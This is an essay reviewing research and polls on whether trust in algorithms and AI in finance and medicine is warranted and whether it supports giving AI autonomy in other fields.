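# Trust in algorithms in finance and medicine: how it arose, whether it is warranted, and whether it extends to new fields

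## What trusting an algorithm means and when it is warranted

Trust in an algorithm is a person's willingness to depend on software when its mistakes would harm them. People in finance and medicine have depended on software this way for decades, and advocates of automation often cite both fields as proof that algorithms can handle serious decisions. The strength of that proof depends partly on what "trust" means, because people can use a system they distrust or trust one that does not work.

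A robo-adviser is a service that chooses an investment portfolio from a client's answers to a questionnaire and then keeps the portfolio in balance. The first ones opened to the US public around 2010. Algorithmic trading, in which software times and places orders on a market, is older. The New York Stock Exchange began routing orders electronically in 1976, and over the next two decades trading firms automated more and more of their trading decisions. Medical AI began in the 1970s with research programs that recommended antibiotics by following rules from specialists. It reached ordinary clinics after 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Today it also includes chatbots that answer patients' questions and, in Utah, a system that renews prescriptions.

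These systems differ in how they produce answers. Some follow fixed rules written by a programmer, such as selling shares whenever they exceed 60% of a portfolio, and anyone who reads the code can predict the result. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, such as thousands of labelled scans. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the resulting rule and often nobody can read it. A language-model agent is a model that is trained to produce text and can also act over several steps, such as looking up a medical record and then sending a request to a pharmacy.

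Algorithms also differ in whether a person makes the final decision. In decision support, a person does, as when a radiologist reviews the marks that software has placed on a mammogram. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a person's approval, as when a trading program sends its own orders.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Two definitions of trust dominate the research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people at work in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They limited the definition to parties who appear to act with a will of their own, so it fits a colleague better than a program that manages a portfolio. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in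 automation*, considered machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers, and dropped that limit. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Lee and See also describe trust as part of a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of the sequence, acting on the system's output. Researchers measure trust by asking people, by inferring it from what people do, or by both, but they can observe reliance directly. Adoption is the step of bringing a system into use, for example by opening an account or buying a licence. A hospital can adopt mammogram software whose marks its radiologists then ignore.

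Reliance can occur without trust. Imagine a woman with no regular doctor who asks a chatbot whether her rash needs treatment. She suspects that the answer is wrong and follows it anyway, because she has nobody else to ask. Mayer and colleagues foresaw the pattern among people when they noted that a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. The conditions for it are common enough. PBS reported from a Gallup poll that 34% of recent users of AI health information distrusted its accuracy, about as many as trusted it, and in a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 18% of those who used AI for health information called the lack of a regular provider a major reason. (Neither figure shows how many of the distrustful acted on what they read.)

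People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

People may trust or rely on a system that does not work. Demonstrated reliability is how often a system is right or safe, according to evidence from the conditions in which people use it. Lee and See give examples of people trusting equipment more or less than its capabilities justified. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew trusted it too much and did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of the benefit.

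### What makes trust warranted

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. They also describe trust as having good resolution if it rises and falls noticeably as capability does, and functional specificity if a person attaches it to particular functions of a system instead of to the whole. For example, a doctor who trusts a program to spot fractures but not tumours has functionally specific trust.

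Trust can match a system's trustworthiness by accident. Suppose an investor trusts a robo-adviser because its app looks expensive, and the service happens to be sound. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, would call this trust unwarranted, because they define trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the system worse or better, and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, it was based on something else. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

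Few patients or investors can inspect a model, so most need evidence from outside it. Jacovi and colleagues list three sources: expert opinion, records from actual use, and test sets (cases with known answers). They argue that in each case a person is really trusting the evaluation. For example, a scan-reading model's good score on images from one hospital's machines warrants trust elsewhere only to the extent that the images there are similar, the diagnoses in the test set are correct, and the score measures what the user cares about.

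Safeguards can also warrant trust. A client who knows nothing about a trading program's record may still have good reason to depend on it if a working limit caps her losses or a solvent firm must compensate her. Trust is therefore warranted when it matches the algorithm's demonstrated reliability and is based on it, or when it is based on safeguards that work. Mayer and colleagues would hesitate to call the second kind trust. In their account, an employee who cooperates only because a manager will punish any betrayal takes no risk and so trusts nobody. But safeguards around software seldom remove all the risk, and the client is trusting the safeguard for whatever risk remains.

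Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting software. Their argument draws on Annette Baier, who in 1986 distinguished trust from mere reliance by the reaction that is appropriate when it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner may feel disappointed when it breaks but has not been betrayed. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against three accounts of trust. In the first, a person who trusts somebody predicts that they will perform; in the second, the person also expects goodwill; in the third, the person expects them to honour an obligation. Ryan argues that AI can meet only the first account, and that this account describes reliance, not trust. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

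Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, replies that people trust objects all the time. A climber who trusts a rope relies on it without questioning whether it will hold, whereas somebody who crosses a muddy field testing every step relies on the ground without trusting it. Nguyen argues that the climber trusts the rope itself and not just its manufacturer, whose intentions hardly matter when the rope is old and the climber has to judge it after years of wear. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, similarly argue that the conclusion that nobody can trust medical AI follows only if one assumes from the start that trust holds between humans. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a compromise in which reliance is basic and trust is a property of it. On this view, trust is high when a person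 relies on a system with little monitoring or with strong confidence in its reliability.

Both camps accept that people rely on software and can do so well or badly, so much of the dispute is about the word "trust". But if Ryan is right, a patient who says she trusts a diagnostic program can defensibly mean only that she trusts the hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator behind it, and she should ask about their records. Nguyen's account also matters, since it explains that trust is both useful and dangerous because the person who trusts has stopped checking.

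### Two error rates

How well somebody relies on a system comes down to two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. As probabilities:

over-reliance = P(accept | system wrong)

under-reliance = P(reject | system right)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate counts only the cases described to the right of the bar. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 90 of them correct, and a user responds as follows.

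| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 87 | 8 |
| User rejects | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 90 | 10 |

The user rejects 3 of the algorithm's 90 correct answers, an under-reliance rate of 3.3%, and accepts 8 of its 10 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%.

Cruder measures hide this. The user agrees with the system in 95 cases out of 100, which could be mistaken for well-placed confidence. If the questions are yes-or-no, so that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, the user ends up right 89 times, one fewer than the system alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Either rate of error is easy to reduce by increasing the other, since a user who rejects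 everything has no over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore counts reliance as appropriate only when people avoid both errors.

Both rates have limits. If the user would have reached the same answer unaided in, say, 80 of the 87 cases, researchers can't use those 80 to judge whether the user can tell good advice from bad. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, then see the advice, then revise. Researchers can then count how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the system's right one, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it despite wrong advice. The sample can also be too small. The 80% above comes from ten cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 49% to 94%. A more reliable system makes fewer errors, so it is harder to measure how often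 users would catch them.

All of this concerns decision support. Raees and Papangelis note that every definition of appropriate reliance in their review assumes a person who keeps control of the final decision. When a system acts autonomously, people decide whether to adopt it but do not accept or reject each answer, so every error takes effect, as if over-reliance were 100%. The decision to adopt it should therefore depend on how often it errs, how much harm its errors do and what safeguards surround it.

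### When nobody knows the right answer

To calculate either rate, somebody must know which answers were right, which is easy to arrange in an experiment. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 UK adults an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. The researchers knew the true diagnosis of each lesion, so they could compare each person's trust ratings with the system's performance on the same cases. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is perhaps unsurprising because the participants never saw the diagnoses.

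Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust, or matching it to reliability, requires "an oracle judging *correctness*", which many real decisions lack. Such an oracle exists for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where people can list the possible states and consequences in advance. In large-world problems they cannot, and even the goal may be unclear. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who asks a program which of two paths is shorter before a storm. The program answers correctly, but the hiker slips in the rain on the treeless path it recommends and suffers a head injury. The advice was reliable but answered too narrow a question. They add that a system may change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging it. They say researchers have applied the idea of calibration to fields including financial investment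 and medical diagnosis without examining whether its assumptions hold.

The objection is strong for single decisions. There is no known correct answer to whether a particular woman of 60 should hold 40% or 60% of her savings in shares, and a bad year afterwards would not prove the choice wrong. But researchers can still compare outcomes across many cases. They can follow thousands of investors with and without a robo-adviser and compare returns after fees, or assign patients at random to care with and without a diagnostic program and count deaths and readmissions. Jacovi and colleagues similarly note that records from actual use may lack known answers and that a weaker signal may have to stand in for them.

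Part of the point holds even if this reply is correct. A comparison of averages can warrant a general policy of relying on a system, but it cannot tell a user which recommendations to refuse, so the two error rates remain unknown. Somebody also has to choose which outcome to compare, and an investor who cares most about sleeping well may not care about the highest average return. Benk and Sokol do not say that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that judging decisions by process alone is counterintuitive, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

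### The argument from precedent

The argument from precedent is that because people trust algorithms in finance and medicine, algorithms in other fields should have similar autonomy. It has three premises.

1. People and institutions trust algorithms with serious decisions in finance and medicine.
2. That trust is warranted, because it matches and rests on the algorithms' demonstrated reliability there, or because it rests on safeguards that work.
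3. Other fields resemble finance and medicine in the respects that make the trust warranted.

The conclusion is that people may trust algorithms with similar autonomy in those other fields.

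## What experiments show about how people take algorithmic advice

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, who studied each case and formed a judgement, with predictions by formulas, which combined a few facts about the case, such as test scores, using fixed weights. The formulas did better at predicting matters such as academic performance and parole violations. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies on human health and behaviour. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that the formulas in Grove's review were 10% more accurate than the experts on average, and outperformed them far more often than the reverse.

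Refusing an algorithm can be a mistake, because if a formula usually matches or beats the expert, someone who always sides with the expert will rarely gain and will often lose. Many professionals have refused algorithms anyway. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions. But Meehl and Grove compared formulas with experts in studies where the outcomes were known, so their results give no reason to trust a product that nobody has checked against known outcomes.

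### Losing confidence after seeing an error

Dietvorst and colleagues studied when people reject a better algorithm. In the first of their 2015 experiments, 361 participants in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business degree. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict each real former applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group watched the model assess 15 applicants and saw the true result each time, another made its own 15 predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

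The model's predictions were worth $1.78 on average, and the participants' own were worth $1.38. But participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same thing happened in three more experiments. In two of them, participants ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, they chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in their own work can't be the whole explanation. Across all five experiments in the paper, 83% of the participants who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

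Participants also estimated how often each forecaster would land within 5 percentiles of the true result. In the first experiment, the control group guessed 47% for the model and 37% for themselves, while participants who had watched only the model guessed 28% and 33%. The bonuses imply that the true figures were about 18% and 14%. Watching the model therefore made people's estimate of it more accurate, but they still overestimated themselves and so ranked the two in the wrong order. Participants who had seen both forecasters ranked them correctly, at 37% and 32%, and their estimate for the model was more accurate than the control group's. Yet across the experiments, people who had seen both mostly bet on the human, which made their choices worse than the control group's.

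Most participants who had not seen the model perform chose it, so these results do not show a general dislike of algorithms, though later researchers have often cited the paper as if it had found one.

In 2016 the same researchers looked for a way to keep people from abandoning a better model. They asked 288 participants to predict how high-school students had scored on a maths test, again as percentiles, and informed them beforehand that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to take the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions, 73% did. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the researchers varied the amount of control:

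| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People with some control made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who could modify the predictions were also more likely to believe the model predicted better than they did.

A change of 2 percentiles hardly matters to a prediction that is typically off by 17.5. Letting people adjust the predictions therefore made them rely more on the model without making the predictions much more accurate. This helped here because the model predicted better than its users. But the same small amount of control might increase reliance on a bad model just as much, while doing very little to protect people from its errors.

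### Preferring advice that carries an algorithm's label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, showed participants no track record for the model and varied only what the adviser was called. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half read that it came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm averaged the guesses of 415 people.

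The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The weight a person gives to advice runs from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. Somebody who first guesses 143 pounds, reads the advice of 163 and settles on 153 gives it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people predicted the ranking of pop songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. They also asked 199 active researchers in the field to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and these researchers expected people to be averse to the algorithm's advice.

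The word "appreciation" can suggest too much enthusiasm. According to the literature that Logg and colleagues review, people should usually give one random stranger's estimate a weight of 0.5, and an average of 415 guesses deserves more. Both groups therefore gave good advice too little weight, and the word "algorithm" reduced the error. Both groups saw the same number, so the label gave them no information about its accuracy.

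The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice Dietvorst and colleagues usually offered. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Much apparent distrust of algorithms may be people's confidence in their own judgment, and an experiment can separate the two only if it includes a human adviser for comparison.

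### Patients who think their case is different

In medicine a mistake can do more harm than the loss of a small bonus, and the advice is about the person receiving it. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use healthcare from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. They attributed this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook whatever is unusual about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when participants were choosing for somebody else, and when the AI supported a human doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

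The worry that an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about a patient is reasonable in some cases, because a model trained mostly on one kind of patient may do badly on another. But a person's sense of being unique is a poor guide to whether she is medically unusual, and calling a model "personalised" does not make it any better at handling rare cases. The worry also disappears when the patient is somebody else, which should not happen if it reflected a real weakness of the system.

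Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, add a second cause. People find algorithms hard to understand, and their belief that they understand how human doctors decide is largely an illusion. A patient who prefers her doctor's reasoning because it seems less of a black box may understand it about as poorly as she understands the algorithm's.

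Longoni and colleagues wrote that resistance to medical AI persisted even when the AI performed better than a human provider. Pezzo and Beckstead disputed this using the same data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020). In three of the original experiments, on skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, participants compared a human provider with an alternative on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the alternative. When the alternative was an equally accurate AI, average scores were at or below 4. On average, participants preferred the AI when it was more accurate, with scores between 4.64 and 5.25 when it was slightly more accurate and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much more accurate.

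Longoni and colleagues had compared these scores with those for a superior human, which were higher still. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. In their view, people count it against medical AI that it is a machine, but better performance can make up for that. On this reading the two sides barely disagree. As a rough measure of the trade-off, Pezzo and Beckstead calculate that differences in accuracy affected the ratings two to three times as much as whether the alternative was human.

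### Delegating investments

An investor who delegates to a manager gives up more control than one who takes advice, because the manager then acts without asking. Experiments on whether people prefer to delegate to a human or an algorithm have produced different results. Holzmeister and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, let members of the public delegate investment decisions to an algorithm or to finance professionals. Participants favoured the algorithm, then professionals whose pay was aligned with the client's interests, then professionals on a fixed payment. Germann and Merkle (2022), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, had young adults tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. These participants cared about returns and had no strong preference about who earned them. After a bad result, they didn't lose confidence in the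 algorithm any faster than in the human.

The designs probably account for much of the difference. Holzmeister and colleagues varied how the professionals were paid, which drew attention to a conflict of interest that an algorithm does not obviously have, though the company selling it may well have one. Germann and Merkle's participants could follow returns instead, and people who have results to judge by may care less about who or what manages the money.

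It is less clear why those participants, unlike people in the admissions experiment, did not punish the algorithm for its errors. One possibility is that an investment loss doesn't look like an error, since even a sound portfolio can lose money in a bad month. In admissions, an applicant's true percentile shows exactly how far a prediction missed. Random variation in returns also makes skill hard to distinguish from luck, and Germann and Merkle found that participants could not tell the two apart. A few periods of returns are weak evidence of a manager's skill, even though following them can look like responding to evidence.

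Other finance experiments have had mixed results. *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice*, a draft review (Jonaityte, 2026), describes work by Niszczota and Kaszás in which people preferred human investment managers to algorithmic ones. In an experiment with 334 people, Mahmud, Islam and Krishnan (*Human-Robo-advisor collaboration in decision-making*, 2025) found that participants tended to rely on robo-advisers. Their reliance depended on information about the adviser's performance, which is sensible, but also on whether the advice was framed in terms of gains or losses, which doesn't affect its quality.

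### How two meta-analyses reconcile the results

A meta-analysis combines many studies by converting their results to a common scale. Two meta-analyses from 2025 use Cohen's d, which here is people's average response to AI minus their average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the responses. A positive d means that people responded more favourably to AI on average. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means that about 69% of responses to humans are more favourable than the average response to AI.

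Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, collected 442 such results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Their capability-personalisation framework predicts that people appreciate AI only when they think that it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. The average d was 0.27 in those cases and −0.50 in all others.

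To test the framework, Qin and colleagues had coders rate each kind of decision on both questions. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* they show all four combinations, here after the removal of eight outlying results:

| AI's perceived capability | Perceived need for personalisation | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| High | High | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
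| Low | High | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Low | Low | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The second row shows that when a task seems personal, people resist a capable AI about as much as an incapable one, although this result comes from only 14 samples. The prediction intervals estimate where most new results of each kind would fall. Even in the favourable first row, the interval extends below zero, so the framework describes averages much better than it predicts any particular case.

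Forecasting a share price belongs in the first row. People tend to think that software handles large amounts of numerical data better than they do, and tomorrow's price is the same whoever asks. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), an account of the research published by one researcher's business school, gives stock trends as a case where people readily turn to AI. A diagnosis belongs in the second row, or in the third if the patient also doubts the AI's ability. The same account describes patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for identifying skin cancer, because they feel that medical decisions require understanding their circumstances.

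The contrast, though, is more between tasks than between finance and medicine. A robo-adviser that plans a client's retirement has to consider her age, debts and tolerance for risk, so she may see its advice as personal, like a diagnosis. People in different roles can also see the same task differently. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who regards the ranking of CVs as impersonal while the applicants regard it as very personal.

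The framework also concerns how capable people think an algorithm is, and they may be wrong. Share prices are notoriously hard to forecast, while some AI systems have matched or beaten doctors at diagnosing skin cancer. If people welcome algorithmic share price forecasts but resist algorithmic diagnoses, they may be trusting algorithms more where the evidence for them is weaker.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants, sorted them by field, period and method, and found mild aversion overall, with an average d of −0.21. In the *Descriptive Statistics* they posted, the average was −0.26 for investing and finance and −0.19 for healthcare, a gap well within the margin of error. It was −0.45 for law and public safety and −0.80 for transport, although only seven results concerned transport. The similarity of finance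 and healthcare is consistent with the first framework, since each field includes both personal and impersonal tasks.

These averages show that when experiments offer a choice, people lean slightly towards the human in both finance and medicine. This bears on the first premise of the argument from precedent, which is that people trust algorithms with serious decisions in those fields. People are also warier of AI with extensive autonomy (an average of −0.28) than of AI with limited autonomy (−0.05), which fits Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance disappeared when a doctor kept the decision. People who are happy for software to advise their doctor may therefore still object to it replacing the doctor.

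Aversion has weakened. The average was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the recent group, people on average rated the AI about as competent as humans (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still favoured humans. People may come to think that a system is good before they are comfortable using it. The newest study in the collection dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about people who have since used chatbots every day for years.

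The two meta-analyses have conflicting findings about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found stronger aversion to robots than to any other type of AI. Neither finding is secure, because the second comes from only 13 results and the two teams chose different studies. Their findings on the role of competence agree more closely. In *From Tools to Agents*, a third meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) similarly list capability among the main influences on acceptance.

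### Warnings and performance figures

Companies can try to match users' trust to a system's reliability by warning users or by publishing how well the system performs. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study, tested warnings. In it, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short advisory texts about finance, medicine or wellness, and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Trust was high throughout, averaging 3.94 out of 5. Medical texts scored 4.15, financial texts 3.85 and texts about AI 3.84, and the difference between fields was statistically significant. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. One participant said that a warning increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

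The study is weak evidence about AI in finance or medicine. The financial and medical texts carried ordinary disclaimers, such as "This is general information, not medical advice", and only the AI texts warned that the content might be inaccurate. Most participants were highly educated, and they only rated texts and did not have to act on advice. The measure of influence is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from people who saw a banner. Todkar did not vary whether the texts were correct, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning helps people reject bad advice or makes them doubt all advice.

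A standard disclaimer is a weak guide to reliability because the same words appear on good and bad answers. Performance figures are a better guide, since they can differ between a good system and a bad one, and people respond to them. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, where negative values favour the human, the average d was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when the two were equal and −0.11 when the AI was better. People were thus more favourable to the AI when it performed better relative to the human, but they still favoured the human when the two were equal and showed no clear preference for the AI even when it was better.

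How an algorithm's accuracy is presented also affects how much people use its advice. Jonaityte's review describes experiments by You, Yang and Li in which a simple summary of accuracy raised trust without reducing use of the advice, while a more elaborate presentation made people use the advice less. Daschner and Obermaier, also covered in the review, varied the quality of the advice. Bad advice lowered trust sharply, but nearly perfect advice did not necessarily earn more trust than moderately good advice. People may therefore give a system little credit for improving and lose more trust in it after a visible failure than its record justifies.

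Of the cues in these experiments, a clear comparison of the algorithm's accuracy with a human's is the best guide to reliability, provided that the figures are true and describe cases like the user's own. An observed error is also evidence, but people tend to judge the algorithm by its errors without judging themselves by the same standard. Researchers have seldom given participants a clear comparison of accuracy. The AI's performance relative to the human was unspecified in 275 of the 440 results that Zehnle and colleagues collected, and only 21 results came from field settings. Most of the experimental evidence therefore shows how people react, usually in a laboratory or an online survey, to a system whose record they don't know.

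## What surveys show about use and trust in money and health

Polls test the first premise of the argument from precedent more directly than experiments do, because pollsters ask people about tools from their own lives. Most of the recent polls cover the United States, and most of their questions are about chatbots.

### Confidence in AI about money

Between 20 March and 6 April 2026, Gallup asked 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over where they had sought financial guidance in the past year and how much confidence they had in each source's expertise in managing money. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that 79% had at least some confidence in financial advisers, while no more than 30% had at least some confidence in AI. About a quarter had a great deal of confidence in advisers, and only 3% had a great deal in AI. Edward Jones states in *More than Half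 of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* that it commissioned the survey. The firm sells advice from human advisers, so it had an interest in the result.

News outlets gave different figures for how many people had used AI this way. InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) reported 18% of US adults, and Morga's headline, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), rounded this up. But Gallup's 18% is a share of the people who had sought guidance from at least one source. Those people make up three-quarters of adults, so about 13% or 14% of all adults had asked AI about money.

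Gallup's survey does not prove that people use AI without trusting it, although commentators present it that way. The 3% figure is a share of all adults, not just users, and it excludes everyone with "some" confidence, so it does not support InvestmentNews's claim that almost none of the users trusted the answer. On Gallup's figures, the share of adults with at least some confidence in AI is probably about twice the share who had asked it for guidance, so every user could have at least some confidence. Pollsters would need to ask users whether they trust AI to find out how many use it without trusting it.

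### Trust among people who use AI for health

Pollsters have done this in health. The non-profit West Health ran one such poll with Gallup, which Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, describe. KFF ran two, and Pew Research Center ran another, which Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report. Their estimates of use depend on what they counted:

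| Poll | Dates | US adults asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese (West Health-Gallup) | 27 October to 22 December 2025 | More than 5,500 | In the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF, March | 24 February to 2 March 2026 | 1,343 | In the past year | 32% |
| KFF, June | 7 to 31 May 2026 | 2,480 | At least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | 22 to 28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever, for any of eight reasons | 34% |

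KFF's June survey asked how often, if at all, people used AI tools or chatbots to find health information and advice. A headline could have put use at about 60% by adding the 31% who answered "occasionally" to the more frequent users. Use is rising by any definition. The monthly figure was 17% in June 2024.

Poll results on trust seem to conflict. West Health-Gallup asked people how much they "trust or distrust the accuracy" of health information and advice from AI tools or chatbots (*Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*). Recent users split almost evenly between trusting it, distrusting it and doing neither, and only 4% trusted it strongly. In KFF's March poll, however, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information.

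Most of the difference probably arises because West Health and Gallup offered a neutral answer and KFF did not. The share of users who expressed distrust is almost the same in both polls, at 34% and about 31%, so KFF respondents without strong views seem to have chosen "a fair amount" of trust. Both polls imply that roughly 9% of US adults use AI for health while distrusting it. Whether most other users trust it depends on how one counts the undecided.

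Trust was much lower, at 18%, among people who had not used AI for physical health. Across both groups, about a third of all adults expressed trust. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it, and a single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

Ohio State University's medical centre asked whether people were open to AI as part of their care. In 2024, 52% of 1,006 people were, according to Healio's *Survey* (2024). Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) repeated the poll with 1,007 adults between 16 and 20 January 2026 and found 42%, a bigger fall than chance would easily produce in samples of this size. The fall is compatible with the growth in chatbot use, because a person can be happy to consult a chatbot at home and still object to a clinic using AI in her treatment.

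In the same poll, 51% of adults reportedly had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, but that figure is doubtful as a share of all adults. Ohio State also reported that 62% used AI to understand symptoms, whereas in KFF's March poll, taken weeks later and largely from the same panel, only 27% of adults had used it in the past year to look up symptoms or general information about physical health. The web address of the pollster SSRS's page on the survey refers to "those who use AI", which suggests that the percentages cover only AI users. According to Raynes and Maese, about 70% of adults have used AI for some purpose, so the 51% would then be about 36% of all adults. Even that is more than the share who told KFF they had used AI for health at all in the past year. Ohio State did not publish the exact question, and respondents had to judge what counted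 as important.

### Letting AI act

The argument from precedent is about letting AI act on its own, and people are much less willing to let AI act than to let it advise. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 US adults on 4 December 2025, 31% trusted AI at least somewhat to provide information or recommendations. Four days later, YouGov asked a separate sample of 1,187 how much they trusted AI systems "to go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions". 18% trusted them at least somewhat, and 53% did not. When YouGov asked which tasks people would never trust AI with, 68% chose acting on their behalf without their reviewing each action. In YouGov's British version, 72% chose this and 64% chose making financial decisions.

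The consultancy EY surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026). In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention, and 11% had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks, though some of them may have been thinking of ordinary automatic payments. For investment decisions, 14% preferred an AI that acts by itself, 53% preferred an AI assistant, and 33% wanted no AI. EY, which advises companies on adopting AI, presents the minority who let AI act for them as the start of a rapid shift towards autonomy. That may be right, but one survey can't show how fast this group is growing.

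The polls are little evidence that the public trusts algorithms to make serious decisions alone. At most, they show that many people will take an algorithm's advice, which is a weaker precedent for trusting algorithms in new fields.

### Why people use tools they do not fully trust

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest international study of the subject, found that people who trusted AI more also used it more, with a correlation of 0.48. Differences in trust therefore account statistically for less than a quarter of the differences in use (0.48 squared is 0.23). Much of the rest must come from other things, such as what AI costs and what else is available.

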